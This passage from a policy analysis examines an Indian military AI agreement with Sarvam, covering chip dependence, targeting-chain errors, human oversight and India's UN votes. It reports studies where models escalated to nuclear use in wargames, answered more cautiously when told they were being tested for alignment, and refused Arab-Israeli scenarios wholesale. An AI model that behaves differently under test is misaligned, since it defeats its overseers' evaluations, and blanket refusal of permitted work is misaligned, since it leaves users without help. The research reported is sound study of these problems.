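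Nvidia has also become stricter about its customers. By July it had reportedly drawn up a list of approved buyers in parts of Asia. Analysts interviewed for *New rules of AI chip access* (Singal, 2026) expected Indian buyers to face delays and paperwork more than refusals, although one warned that geopolitics could change this. On 1 December the news agency IANS reported that Nvidia would make some cloud companies outside the United States use a tool that verifies where its chips are, so that American officials can audit them (*Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). Yotta could well be one of these companies. If the forces rented processors from such a company, a foreign government could learn where the processors were, which is a good reason for the forces to own their machines.

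A complete ban therefore looks unlikely in the near future. But armed forces plan for unlikely events, and the United States might well restrict supplies during a war to press India to accept a ceasefire.

### What would happen after a cut-off

If the forces had bought 800 Nvidia processors and the United States then banned sales to India, the system would at first work as before. A clerk could still search maintenance reports and an analyst could still translate a message, since the model's weights and the processors would both be in India. If 5% of the processors failed each year and nobody could replace them, about 620 would remain after five years. The forces could keep the most important services running by shutting down others. They would have more trouble if they suddenly needed twice as much capacity, as they might in a war.

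Building a better model would be harder but possible. The IndiaAI Mission's pool of processors is about nine times as large as the group Sarvam trained on. If the government gave Sarvam priority, the company could train another model of similar or larger size on machines already in India, but other companies and universities would lose computing time. Foreign developers would meanwhile move to faster chips, so India's models would fall further behind each year, with the worst effects in cyber defence.

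India is looking for a way to end this dependence. In April 2026 the government-funded project BharatGen agreed with two parts of the Indian engineering group L&T, one of them a chip company, to design and build an AI computing platform, according to w.media's *BharatGen and L&T sign MoU to build India's Sovereign AI compute platform* (2026). If this leads to an Indian AI processor, a foreign factory such as TSMC's would probably still have to make it, because India has no plant for the most advanced chips. Such a processor is very unlikely to help the armed forces during Sarvam's five-year agreement.

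### Is "sovereign" the right word?

Partial independence would be worth having. If the forces used an American model through the internet, its supplier could end their access within hours and might be able to see what officers asked. If they ran Sarvam's models on their own machines, their secrets would stay in India and they would have years to adapt to a ban on foreign supplies. They would also have Indian engineers who know how to train a replacement. Full independence is an unreasonable test, since even American AI companies depend on chips made in Taiwan.

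Calling the system Indian "from silicon to application" can hide the remaining risk. A general who hears that description may see no reason to pay for spare processors. The forces also can't fully inspect a foreign processor for hidden flaws, and an air gap reduces that danger but doesn't remove it. Hiring a second Indian developer would do little to reduce the dependence on foreign suppliers because, according to Puri, BharatGen, Soket, Gnani and CoRover all use Nvidia's technology too.

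"Indian-controlled" would more fairly describe what Sarvam can offer, and Indian control is worth paying for. The forces could reduce much of the remaining risk by writing purchase contracts that require a list of foreign parts and a stock of spares. They could also ask Sarvam to show its models running on AMD's processors, which would protect them in a dispute with Nvidia but not against an American ban, because AMD is also American.

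## How would AI help with decisions and targeting, and how reliable is it?

AI could speed up every step between noticing something on a battlefield and attacking it, but a mistake at one step can easily cause another at the next. Published experiments on military advice raise doubts about AI's reliability. Language models gave very different answers when researchers changed a question's wording, its language or the deadline. Some people followed AI advice that they could have checked and found to be wrong.

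### The steps from sensor to shooter

Sarvam mentioned the sensor-to-shooter loop in its announcement but did not say which parts its software would handle. In general terms, the loop has seven steps.

| Step | What happens | AI that could help | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A sensor picks up something unusual, such as a warm spot in a forest | Image or signal model | Flags a campfire |
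| Identification | Staff work out what it is and whose it is | Image model | Takes a fuel tanker for a missile launcher |
| Data fusion | Staff combine it with other reports | Tracking software, with a language model for written reports | Counts one gun twice |
| Ranking | Staff put possible targets in order of urgency | Scoring program | Puts an empty launcher above a loaded one |
| Recommendation | Staff suggest an action and a weapon | Planning software, language model or agent | Overlooks a clinic next door |
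| Human decision | A commander approves, refuses or asks for more | Language model that summarises the evidence | Leaves out a doubtful detail |
| Assessment | Staff find out what the attack did | Image model | Reports a wrecked decoy as a wrecked gun |

Image models suit detection and identification because they can learn what a vehicle looks like from thousands of labelled pictures. Language models suit text tasks, such as pulling times and places from patrol reports. An agent could link several steps, for example by requesting a second drone flight over an unclear object and then updating the map.

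*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent might maintain a shared map for a group of warships. The agent would find gaps in the map and choose which ship's radar or submarine's sonar to request more data from. This would save the watch officers work, but the agent's choices would affect what the commander knew. If it kept requesting data from the wrong ship, an enemy submarine could pass undetected without anyone realising a better sensor was available.

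In *The Age of AI Warfare*, the Indian brigadier Bhatia (2025) imagines an AI system guiding an attack from start to finish. A language model matches an object's heat, shape, sound and radio emissions against military data and identifies it as a Chinese-made self-propelled gun. The system offers three ways to attack, and the commander approves one. A small drone then detects movement in the wreck, and the AI sends a second weapon without a commander's approval. Bhatia calls such warfare "reality today" but gives no source for a system that does all of this.

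### How an early error carries forward

Suppose a drone photographs a lorry carrying a drilling rig, and an image model labels it a missile launcher with 60% confidence. Fusion software links it to a radio message from the same valley that came from a different unit. The ranking program moves it to the top of the list because launchers are urgent. A language model then writes that two sources indicate a launcher preparing to fire, and leaves out the 60%. To the commander, a doubtful guess now looks like a confirmed report. After the attack, the staff may record a destroyed launcher, and engineers could later use that record to train the image model to repeat the mistake.

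A long chain of steps is reliable only if each step is very reliable. If each of six steps went right 95% of the time and nobody caught the errors, the whole chain would go right only about 74% of the time. Good staff officers will catch some errors, but only if they see the evidence. The forces could help by keeping the original image and its confidence score attached to the report at every step.

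Agents make the chain harder to test because it can differ from one run to the next. Richard and colleagues explain that small variations build up as each output becomes the next input, so the same starting data can lead to quite different results. An agent that remembers earlier work also changes from week to week, even if nobody updates it. The researchers reviewed 240 testing practices and interviewed a dozen experts but ran no experiments, so they can't say how large these effects would be in a real headquarters. This already matters in practice because the US Department of War launched a programme in June 2026 in which agents will scan intelligence and present options to commanders.

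### Why most alerts could be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when real targets are rare. In an invented example, a drone survey covers 10,000 objects, including lorries, sheds and rocks, and 50 of them are real targets. The detector finds 94% of the real targets and wrongly flags 2% of everything else.

- Correct alerts: 94% of 50 = 47
- False alerts: 2% of 9,950 = 199
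- Share of alerts that are right: 47 ÷ (47 + 199) = about 19%

About four in five alerts are wrong, and the detector has still missed three targets. Its supplier could truthfully say that it finds 94% of targets and judges 98% of all objects correctly. (The 94% happens to match the Army's accuracy claim for Operation Sindoor.)

The same detector would look excellent on a test range where half of the 10,000 objects were targets. It would give 4,700 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so 98% of its alerts would be right. A buyer therefore needs to know how common targets were in the test and how common they are likely to be along the border.

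Engineers can reduce false alerts by making the detector stricter. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other objects, there would be about 10 false alerts, and 82% of all alerts would be right. But a stricter detector usually misses more real targets too. Engineers could instead check each alert with a second sensor. If the second sensor were just as good and made unrelated mistakes, about 44 real targets and 4 false ones would pass both checks, so 92% of the confirmed alerts would be right. But the mistakes are often related. For example, a decoy with the shape and heat of a tank could fool both a camera and a thermal sensor.

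### Work where mistakes cost less

The same error rates would be acceptable in a workshop. If the 10,000 objects were vehicle parts and the software flagged 246 for inspection, mechanics would waste time on 199 good parts but find 47 worn ones before they failed. Supply planning can also tolerate errors. Subimal Bhattacharjee, a technology policy adviser, writes in NDTV's *'AI-Enabled' Soldiers?* that AI can predict shortages of spare parts, ammunition and fuel weeks before they become critical. A wrong prediction might leave a depot with too many tyres, which it could send elsewhere.

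People also have time to notice mistakes when they use AI for document search, translation and training. A mechanic can open the manual page an answer came from, and an instructor can correct a bad practice question before the lesson. The risk still depends on how the forces use the result. A bad translation of a supplier's letter is a nuisance, but a translated radio intercept that leaves out the word "not" could enter the sensor-to-shooter loop as evidence.

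HQ IDS could use this safer work to learn how often Sarvam's software fails and whether users notice. But good results would be weak evidence of how well the software would do at targeting, which needs different skills.

### Language models in simulated crises

Most public research on AI military advice puts language models in charge of imaginary countries. The most detailed recent example is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

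In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves. Three moves ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose one of them deliberately. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser nuclear move, and a rule that simulated accidents made it more extreme.

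GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, mostly because it held back while they escalated. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. A model that seems cautious in a slow exercise could therefore give very different advice when an ultimatum is about to expire.

The game's rules explain some of this aggression. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won, so a model playing to win had good reason to escalate. It also faced no real consequences for doing so. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable and willing to take risks. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. No people played the same games, so it's unclear from the results whether human leaders would have been more careful under these rules.

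In an earlier study, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave national security experts and language models the same crisis between the United States and China. Payne writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, quotes the original study's weaker claim that models "can be more aggressive". The newer crisis experiments compare models with each other, so there is still little evidence on how models differ from experts, and it comes from old models.

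Rivera and colleagues (2024) had eight simulated countries respond to each other for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions. All the models they tested escalated, sometimes suddenly. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of that experiment to see whether an ordinary user could prevent the escalation. They used a small Mistral model, which they expected to be harder to control than the larger models in the original experiment.

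Two simple changes reduced escalation in the simulations. Turning down the randomness of the model's output cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to consider ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57%, and the simulated countries stopped using nuclear weapons. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that careful instructions can make one model much less aggressive in one game. Escalation still rose by the last day, though to a score of about 6.5 instead of 11.1. The experiment also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that conceded everything could have scored very well. And if fewer than 50 extra words can more than halve the score, a careless or hostile instruction might raise it just as easily.

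### The same facts, different advice

A staff officer would want the same facts to produce roughly the same advice each time. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), Chupilkin gave 20 models 32 versions of a decision about starting a war, varying the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated its willingness to start the war on a scale of 0 to 100, ten times for each version.

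Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one extra sentence: "You are tested for alignment with human values". Average willingness dropped for every model, and the overall average fell from about 21 to 7. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 27 to almost zero. The chance of success had originally had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models, but after the sentence was added, civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12.

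The sentence could simply have prompted the models to give the answers people prefer, so this doesn't prove that they were trying to deceive anyone. But if a model can recognize a safety test, its answers may be more cautious than the advice it gives the armed forces in a real headquarters. Testers could reduce this risk by hiding some test questions among ordinary work.

Language can have an even larger effect. Touchent gave nine models a board game in which one country has nuclear weapons and the other can't retaliate. In one version, the nuclear power is already winning and has no need to attack. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched nuclear weapons in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of the English runs and 13% of the Japanese ones, but in every French and Portuguese run. Five other models launched in most runs in every language.

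The difference seems to come mainly from the language a model reasons in. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet to reason only in English, the launch rate rose from 40% to 93%. When the same English question came with an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%, so a bad translation of the question can't explain the gap.

In this game, launching guaranteed victory and the instructions never mentioned civilians, so the rates are a poor guide to what a model would advise in a real war. The differences between languages are more worrying, because they suggest that two Indian officers could ask the same question, one in Hindi and the other in English, and get different recommendations. The forces could have the model always reason in one language and translate only its final answer, but they would first need to find out which language gives the best advice.

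### Advice in ordinary battles

Most of the decisions that Sarvam's software might support are very different from those in a nuclear crisis. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The models recommended what to do in each scenario. The researchers scored the quality of each decision from 0 to 1 and counted how often the models respected the laws of war.

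The models did best in open country and worse in mountains, forests and cities, where they had more to take into account. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 in open or desert terrain and 0.81 in mountains or forests. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model, scored 0.79 and 0.60. The lower mountain scores matter to India's army, which has to prepare for fighting in the Himalayas. All the models did worse when one side was much stronger than the other, and they struggled when information was missing.

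On the legal questions, Claude Opus 4.6 made acceptable recommendations 92% of the time, and the three large open models did so 76% to 82% of the time. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored 31% to 39%, and some of their recommendations included attacks on hospitals. Compressing the small models to four bits per parameter made them much worse, with Llama 3.2 3B falling from 31% to 7.5%. Compression usually harms larger models, such as Sarvam's, less.

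AI judges scored the answers using checklists that experts in military law helped write. The three judges were among the nine models in the test, and they came first, second and fourth on legal compliance. Those rankings may be accurate, but models can favour answers that resemble their own. Human experts would need to mark at least some of the answers before an army relied on the ranking.

Li and colleagues also found that the closed American models refused every scenario connected with the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused the equally violent ones from the former Soviet Union. An Indian headquarters that relied on a foreign model could discover, perhaps only in a crisis, that it wouldn't discuss Kashmir. This is a practical argument for a domestic model, because Sarvam could remove such refusals.

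### Do people trust AI advice too much?

Sarvam has promised human oversight, but whether that would prevent mistakes depends partly on how people respond to AI advice. They can trust it too much, which psychologists call automation bias, or too little, which they call algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Over-trust depended on how much people knew about AI, and a little knowledge could make them overconfident. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had also attended university.

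Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by looking at its wings and tail. They then received advice, some of it wrong, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the civilians, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

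The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when told it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Paying attention to testing is sensible if the description is accurate, but it means a supplier's exaggerated claims could mislead trained officers too.

Military education may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment can't prove it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the civilians. They also took part three years after the civilians, in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. Neither group was tired or under fire, and none of the cadets was Indian.

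The results on under-trust are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of all cases. However, they counted anyone who didn't change their answer as rejecting the advice, which seems to include people who had agreed with it all along. The true rate of under-trust is probably much lower.

If reviewers over-trusted the invented detector and accepted 8% of its 199 false alerts, about 16 would get through. At 18%, about 36 would. If the reviewers also approved all 47 real targets, between 25% and 43% of the approved targets would be false. An experiment with aircraft pictures can't give the real rate for drone operators, but a human check doesn't remove every error. A better detector may not solve this either. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of over-trust when a system is nearly always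 right, presumably because they stop checking.

### Would people do better without AI?

Defenders of military AI can fairly object that these simulations are not deployed systems. A real headquarters would give a model a narrower job, reliable documents and trained users, and no one is proposing to let it choose a nuclear strike. But conditions could also be harder than in the experiments, because reports would arrive late and the enemy would try to deceive the software. The simulations are therefore most useful for showing which weaknesses to look for, such as sensitivity to deadlines. They can't give a failure rate for a system that Sarvam hasn't built.

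Human staffs also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In that case, more trust in the machine might have saved lives. A fair test would compare the same staff with and without AI, but hardly any public research does this for military decisions.

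Faster analysis could prevent some mistakes. Using an AI targeting system called Maven, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a unit that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Bhattacharjee suggests that AI target recognition could in theory reduce both civilian deaths and attacks on friendly troops. That is plausible if officers use the time they save to recheck doubtful targets, but if they attack ten times as many targets at the same error rate, they will make ten times as many wrong strikes.

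Speed is a particular concern because India and Pakistan are neighbours with nuclear weapons. Bhattacharjee asks on NDTV how India should set its rules for using force if an enemy's AI could escalate faster than commanders can respond. If each country expected the other to decide within minutes, both would be under pressure to give their own officers less time to check. The fighting in May 2025 lasted only four days, so there may be little time to discover that a new system is giving bad advice.

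I don't think these arguments support either a complete ban or quick adoption.

### Indian languages, Pakistan and Sarvam

No published crisis experiment appears to have used an Indian language or a scenario explicitly about India and Pakistan. About a third of the *WARBENCH* scenarios come from Asia, but the researchers hid the countries' names, so readers can't tell whether any involve India.

The closest evidence on how language affects a model's answers is about politics. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) tested the political leanings of 13 models in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Balochi and Pashto. Most leaned liberal and left in English but became more authoritarian in these languages. Sarvam's models cover Urdu, Punjabi and Sindhi. The result shows that English tests can miss how a model's answers change in other languages, but not that a model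 would be more willing to recommend an attack in Urdu.

None of the experiments described here included a Sarvam model, and there appears to be no public test of one in targeting or military decision support. Sarvam 105B is far larger than the laptop models in *WARBENCH* and smaller than its large open models, so their scores are a poor guide to how it would perform.

HQ IDS could fill much of this gap in peacetime. It could give the model the same invented border incident in Hindi, English and Urdu, with and without a deadline, and compare the recommendations. It could then give one group of officers the model and another group only the original reports, and count each group's mistakes. It should make some of the model's answers deliberately wrong to see how many the officers catch.

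## What does the promise of human oversight require?

"Human oversight" could mean that an officer checks every attack, or that a commander draws a boundary on a map and lets a drone choose its targets inside it. Sarvam and HQ IDS haven't said which they mean, and no public Indian rule appears to settle the question. The laws of war apply whatever software the forces use, but they don't set a minimum time for checking a recommendation.

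The promise is only half a sentence in the text that Prokerala carried: "human oversight retained on operational decisions". Like the focus areas listed with it, this may describe the defence ministry's policy more than a duty Sarvam has accepted. Either way, a supplier can't provide oversight alone. Sarvam can build a stop button, a log and a screen that shows the evidence, but the forces have to provide trained officers, enough time and clear orders.

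It's also unclear what counts as an operational decision. Approving an attack surely does. But suppose the software finds 300 possible targets and shows an officer the ten it ranks highest. The officer could decide on each of the ten without learning that a more urgent threat was among the other 290.

### Three kinds of oversight

| Kind of oversight | What the person must know | Time needed | Record to keep |
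|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each attack | What the target is, how old the evidence is and who is nearby | Usually minutes, enough to open the original evidence | What the officer saw, what the software recommended, and the decision with its reason |
| Supervising, with power to stop | What the system is about to do and what a mistake would look like | Longer than it takes to notice a mistake and send the stop order | Every warning, stop order and lost connection |
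| Setting limits beforehand | How the system behaves in such places and who will be there | Hours or days of planning, with perhaps no chance to intervene later | The limits, the test results behind them and who approved them |

Having an officer approve each attack gives the most protection, provided the officer sees more than the software's conclusion. If the software recommends shelling a gun under some trees, the officer needs the drone picture and the time it was taken, because the gun may have been moved since. The system should also save the exact screen the officer saw. An investigator could learn little from a log entry that reads "approved, 14:32", and a later version of the model might describe the same picture differently.

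Supervision suits air defence, where drones can arrive faster than anyone could approve each shot. Suppose a system gives 10 seconds' warning before it fires. If the operator needs six seconds to recognise an airliner and three to press the stop button, they have one second to spare. With a two-second delay on the connection, the stop command would arrive too late. An operator watching five such systems at once might not notice the airliner at all.

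A commander who sets limits for a weapon has to do nearly all the thinking before launch. The order might let a drone attack artillery within four square kilometres for the next 30 minutes. The commander would need to know how often the drone mistakes a lorry for a gun, and whether a market opens in that area that morning. A landmine is a crude version of this, because the soldier who lays it chooses the place but has no say in who steps on it years later.

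An earlier draft of a United Nations text on autonomous weapons said the weapons' effects should be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using them. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected when a later draft dropped these words, arguing that human control isn't meaningful without those qualities. Some participants in the UN talks also wanted earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability back, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol. 14 No. 1*. A commander who sets limits in advance depends most on predictability, while an officer who approves a single attack has more need of an explanation.

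Oversight could also loosen during the agreement's five years. *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Gowri, 2025) recommends that the forces adopt AI in stages. People would first validate the model's output, then intervene only when necessary, and eventually let the system run with minimal intervention. Gowri is a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies, an Indian think tank. The proposal isn't official policy, but it is a respectable view in Indian defence circles. Sarvam's wording wouldn't rule it out, because having a person who could still press a stop button in 2031 would count as oversight.

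India has made one firm public commitment to human oversight, and it concerns nuclear weapons. In February 2026 its foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, that decisions on these weapons would remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Preserving strategic stability remains vital* (2026). He also called human judgement and oversight "essential" in military AI generally, but didn't say what form they should take.

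### How approval becomes a formality

Imagine a headquarters where two officers approve targets. Each officer needs six minutes to check a target properly, which means opening the drone picture, looking for nearby schools and hospitals, and asking whether friendly troops are in the area. Together they can check 20 targets an hour, but new software sends them 60.

After three hours, 120 recommendations are waiting, and many of the targets have moved. The commander tells the officers to keep up. They now have two minutes for each target, which is enough to read the software's summary but not to open the picture. The log still records a person's approval for every attack, and nobody has broken a rule. Experiments on trust in AI advice suggest that officers would approve some of the software's mistakes even without this pressure.

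The headquarters could avoid this by assigning six officers, or by limiting the software to its 20 most urgent recommendations an hour. It could also make each recommendation lapse after 15 minutes unless someone approves it. If the software instead attacked unless an officer objected, the officers would only be supervising it, even if their orders still called this approval.

All of these measures except the extra officers give up some of the speed that makes the software attractive, and that loss matters when the enemy is firing. The forces would do better to decide in peacetime how much speed to give up than to leave the choice to a tired major with a long queue.

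An inspector can use the log to test whether officers are really checking the targets. If officers take 20 seconds per target and refuse one in 500, the software may be excellent or the officers may have stopped checking carefully. To find out which, the inspector could take 100 approved targets and slowly check each one against the original evidence.

### The Evaluating Trustworthy AI framework

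The Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework is the closest thing India has to a rulebook for military AI. General Anil Chauhan, then chief of defence staff, and Samir Kamat, then head of the government's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), launched it on 17 October 2024. According to a press release reproduced by DRDO (2024), Chauhan stressed that AI systems must withstand enemy attacks. The government's AI portal, IndiaAI, describes the framework as pivotal for bringing trustworthy AI into critical defence operations, which presumably include targeting.

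Gowri lists five principles, which apply throughout a system's development. The questions below illustrate what an evaluator might ask and are not the framework's own tests.

- **Reliability and robustness:** Does an image model that works in Rajasthan's desert still work in snow?
- **Safety and security:** Can an enemy mislead it with a decoy or a planted document?
- **Transparency:** Can an analyst find out why it labelled a vehicle as hostile?
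- **Fairness:** Does a translation tool make more mistakes with some dialects than with others?
- **Privacy:** Does it keep the faces of villagers who happened to be in a drone video?

Human oversight is not one of the five principles. The detailed guidelines may cover it, but software that attacked without anyone's approval could in theory do well on all five. The principles also don't set thresholds. Requiring an image model to be reliable means little until someone decides how many false alarms per hundred alerts are acceptable.

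The framework probably does not bind suppliers by itself. Gowri writes that Indian defence AI "lacks explicit, enforceable regulatory mechanisms" and depends on organisations' internal practices, with no legal penalties for ignoring them. A contract could make the framework binding. India's defence acquisition procedure already has a chapter that covers AI projects, so the Army could list specific ETAI tests in a request for proposals and refuse to pay until the software passed. Neither Sarvam nor HQ IDS has said that the MoU requires such tests.

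As of early December 2026, the ministry doesn't appear to have announced a revised framework. It probably needs one, because AI agents, which are harder to test, have become much more common since 2024. Gowri points to a proposal from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, to review military AI repeatedly after the forces start using it. Repeated reviews would suit Sarvam's models because they change with each update.

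The foreign secretary cited the framework in his Geneva speech as evidence that India uses military AI responsibly. Foreign governments would have more reason to believe this if India published a summary of even one completed evaluation.

### Civilian guidelines, privacy and secrecy

India's IT ministry issued general AI governance guidelines in November 2025. They are voluntary and rely mainly on existing laws. *Bharat for AI* (2026), from the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, describes the guidelines' approach as balanced, agile and pro-innovation. The guidelines call for accountability and for systems that people can understand, but they don't cover how an army should approve an attack.

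One of their proposals, a national database of AI incidents, would be worth copying inside the armed forces. If an Army unit found that a model confused two types of missile, a naval unit using the same model should hear about it the same day. The forces could keep the database secret and still get most of the benefit.

Privacy law is likely to be a weak check. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets the central government exempt any state body it names, on grounds that include national security. Rules issued in November 2025 set most of the Act's duties to start only in May 2027. An exempt military body wouldn't have to tell people that it held their data or delete it when they asked. The exemption would probably cover work Sarvam did on that body's behalf, but Sarvam would have a hard time claiming it if it reused soldiers' medical records to improve a civilian product.

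Any Indian citizen could ask HQ IDS for the text of the MoU under the Right to Information Act of 2005. The Act lets public bodies withhold information that would harm national security or reveal trade secrets, unless the public interest in disclosure is greater. It also exempts a list of security organisations from most requests. That list includes the defence research organisation but not the three services as a whole.

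HQ IDS would have good grounds to withhold details of networks or weapons. It would have a weaker case for withholding clauses on who must approve an attack or whether ETAI tests are compulsory. An enemy would gain little from knowing either, and the Act allows an official to release a document with the sensitive passages removed.

### What Parliament and the auditor can check

Members of Parliament can question the defence minister about the agreement. Past answers have included budgets and numbers of AI projects, so a question about how many officers have trained on the software might get a useful reply, though the minister can refuse to answer on security grounds.

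Parliament's Standing Committee on Defence can go further and ask whether HQ IDS has written a common rule for approving AI recommendations. It examines the ministry's budget and hears from officials, and the ministry must respond to its recommendations but can reject them. The committee is unlikely to see the log of a real attack, because it normally stays out of day-to-day administration and the government can withhold a document if disclosure would harm the safety or interests of the state.

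India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, checks how the armed forces spend public money. If a service bought Sarvam's software, the auditor could examine whether the service had followed the purchasing rules, whether the software had passed its acceptance tests and whether anyone was using it. The auditor's reports go to Parliament, where the Public Accounts Committee can question officials about them.

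The auditor examines spending, so it can do little with an MoU that involves no payments. Audits also tend to come years after a purchase, and parts of them can stay secret. The auditor's 2019 report on India's purchase of Rafale fighters from France left out the prices because the ministry insisted. Parliament and the auditor can find out whether the forces have a system of oversight, but they are poorly placed to judge whether an officer properly checked a particular target.

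### India's duties under the laws of war

International humanitarian law, or the laws of war, limits how armed forces fight. India is a party to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, and its Geneva Conventions Act of 1960 makes serious violations a crime. Only the government or an official it appoints can start a case under that Act, so a victim's family can't.

India has not joined Additional Protocol I of 1977, which has the most detailed treaty rules on attacks in wars between states. The protocol requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to call off the attack if the target is found to be civilian. India must still follow the core rules because they are customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Its forces must distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions and avoid attacks whose expected civilian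 harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

India's absence from the protocol matters more before fighting starts, because Article 36 requires members to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. Human Rights Watch notes that these reviews are a legal duty for many states. India isn't bound by the article but could still carry them out voluntarily. Lawyers would have to decide which of Sarvam's programs to review. A search tool for truck manuals clearly isn't a weapon, but a program that ranks targets could affect who dies as much as a new missile would.

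People remain responsible for what the software helps them do. *Box V*, a March 2026 statement by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed wording in the UN draft under which nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. It can still be hard to hold anyone to account. An officer who had two minutes and a misleading summary may have made an honest mistake, while the commander who set the pace never saw the target. Investigators would need records of staffing levels and orders as well as of the officer's click.

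India accepts fewer duties than some other states would like. In India's explanation of its vote on military AI (2025), it told the UN that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that it doesn't consider itself bound by human rights law during conflict, including in its use of military AI. The International Court of Justice, however, has held that human rights law continues to apply in wartime alongside humanitarian law. The disagreement could affect surveillance as well as attacks. If Sarvam's software stored videos of civilians during a war, India wouldn't accept that the international right to privacy limited what the forces did with them.

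### How India has voted on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons find, select and attack targets without human intervention. India's votes on them in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee changed completely in two years.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | India's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | For |

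In 2023, India joined Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia in opposing the first resolution, according to the UN's record of the meeting. That resolution stressed the urgent need to deal with the dangers of these weapons and asked for a report on governments' views. A year later, India argued in its explanation of its abstention (2024) that a group of experts was already covering the full range of concerns. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. India is a member, and an Indian diplomat chaired the group in its first two years.

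The 2025 resolution called on the group to finish the elements of an agreement with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full General Assembly adopted it that December by 164 votes to 6 (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

India's position has probably changed less than its votes. In its explanation of its vote on autonomous weapons (2025), India thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns and said the group should work by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", meaning that states shouldn't decide in advance whether the result would be legally binding. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Lex International, a Geneva organisation that funds policy work, still named India among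 the main opponents of treaty negotiations, along with the United States, Russia and Israel.

India also voted in 2025 for a broader resolution on military AI. The committee approved it by 166 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia among those opposed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. India abstained on two of the resolution's paragraphs because of its position on human rights law.

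India has been more reserved about the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which take place outside the UN. It endorsed neither the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, nor the blueprint from the second, in Seoul in 2024. It doesn't appear to have endorsed the declaration from the third, in Spain in February 2026. All three documents were voluntary, so endorsing them would have placed little legal constraint on India.

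### India's reasons and its critics

India says any rules should come from the CCW because talks there can balance "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives". The convention's members include the main military powers, and they decide by consensus. A treaty without the United States, Russia or China might restrain only countries that had no plans to build such weapons. India has long had border disputes with Pakistan and China, and it would take a risk by giving up a weapon that either of them kept.

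India has taken a similar approach to landmines. It hasn't joined the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, arguing that the mines have a legitimate defensive role until effective alternatives are available. It does follow the CCW's less strict rules on mines, and says it has stopped making mines that detectors can't find. This suggests that India will accept limits on how it uses a weapon more readily than a ban.

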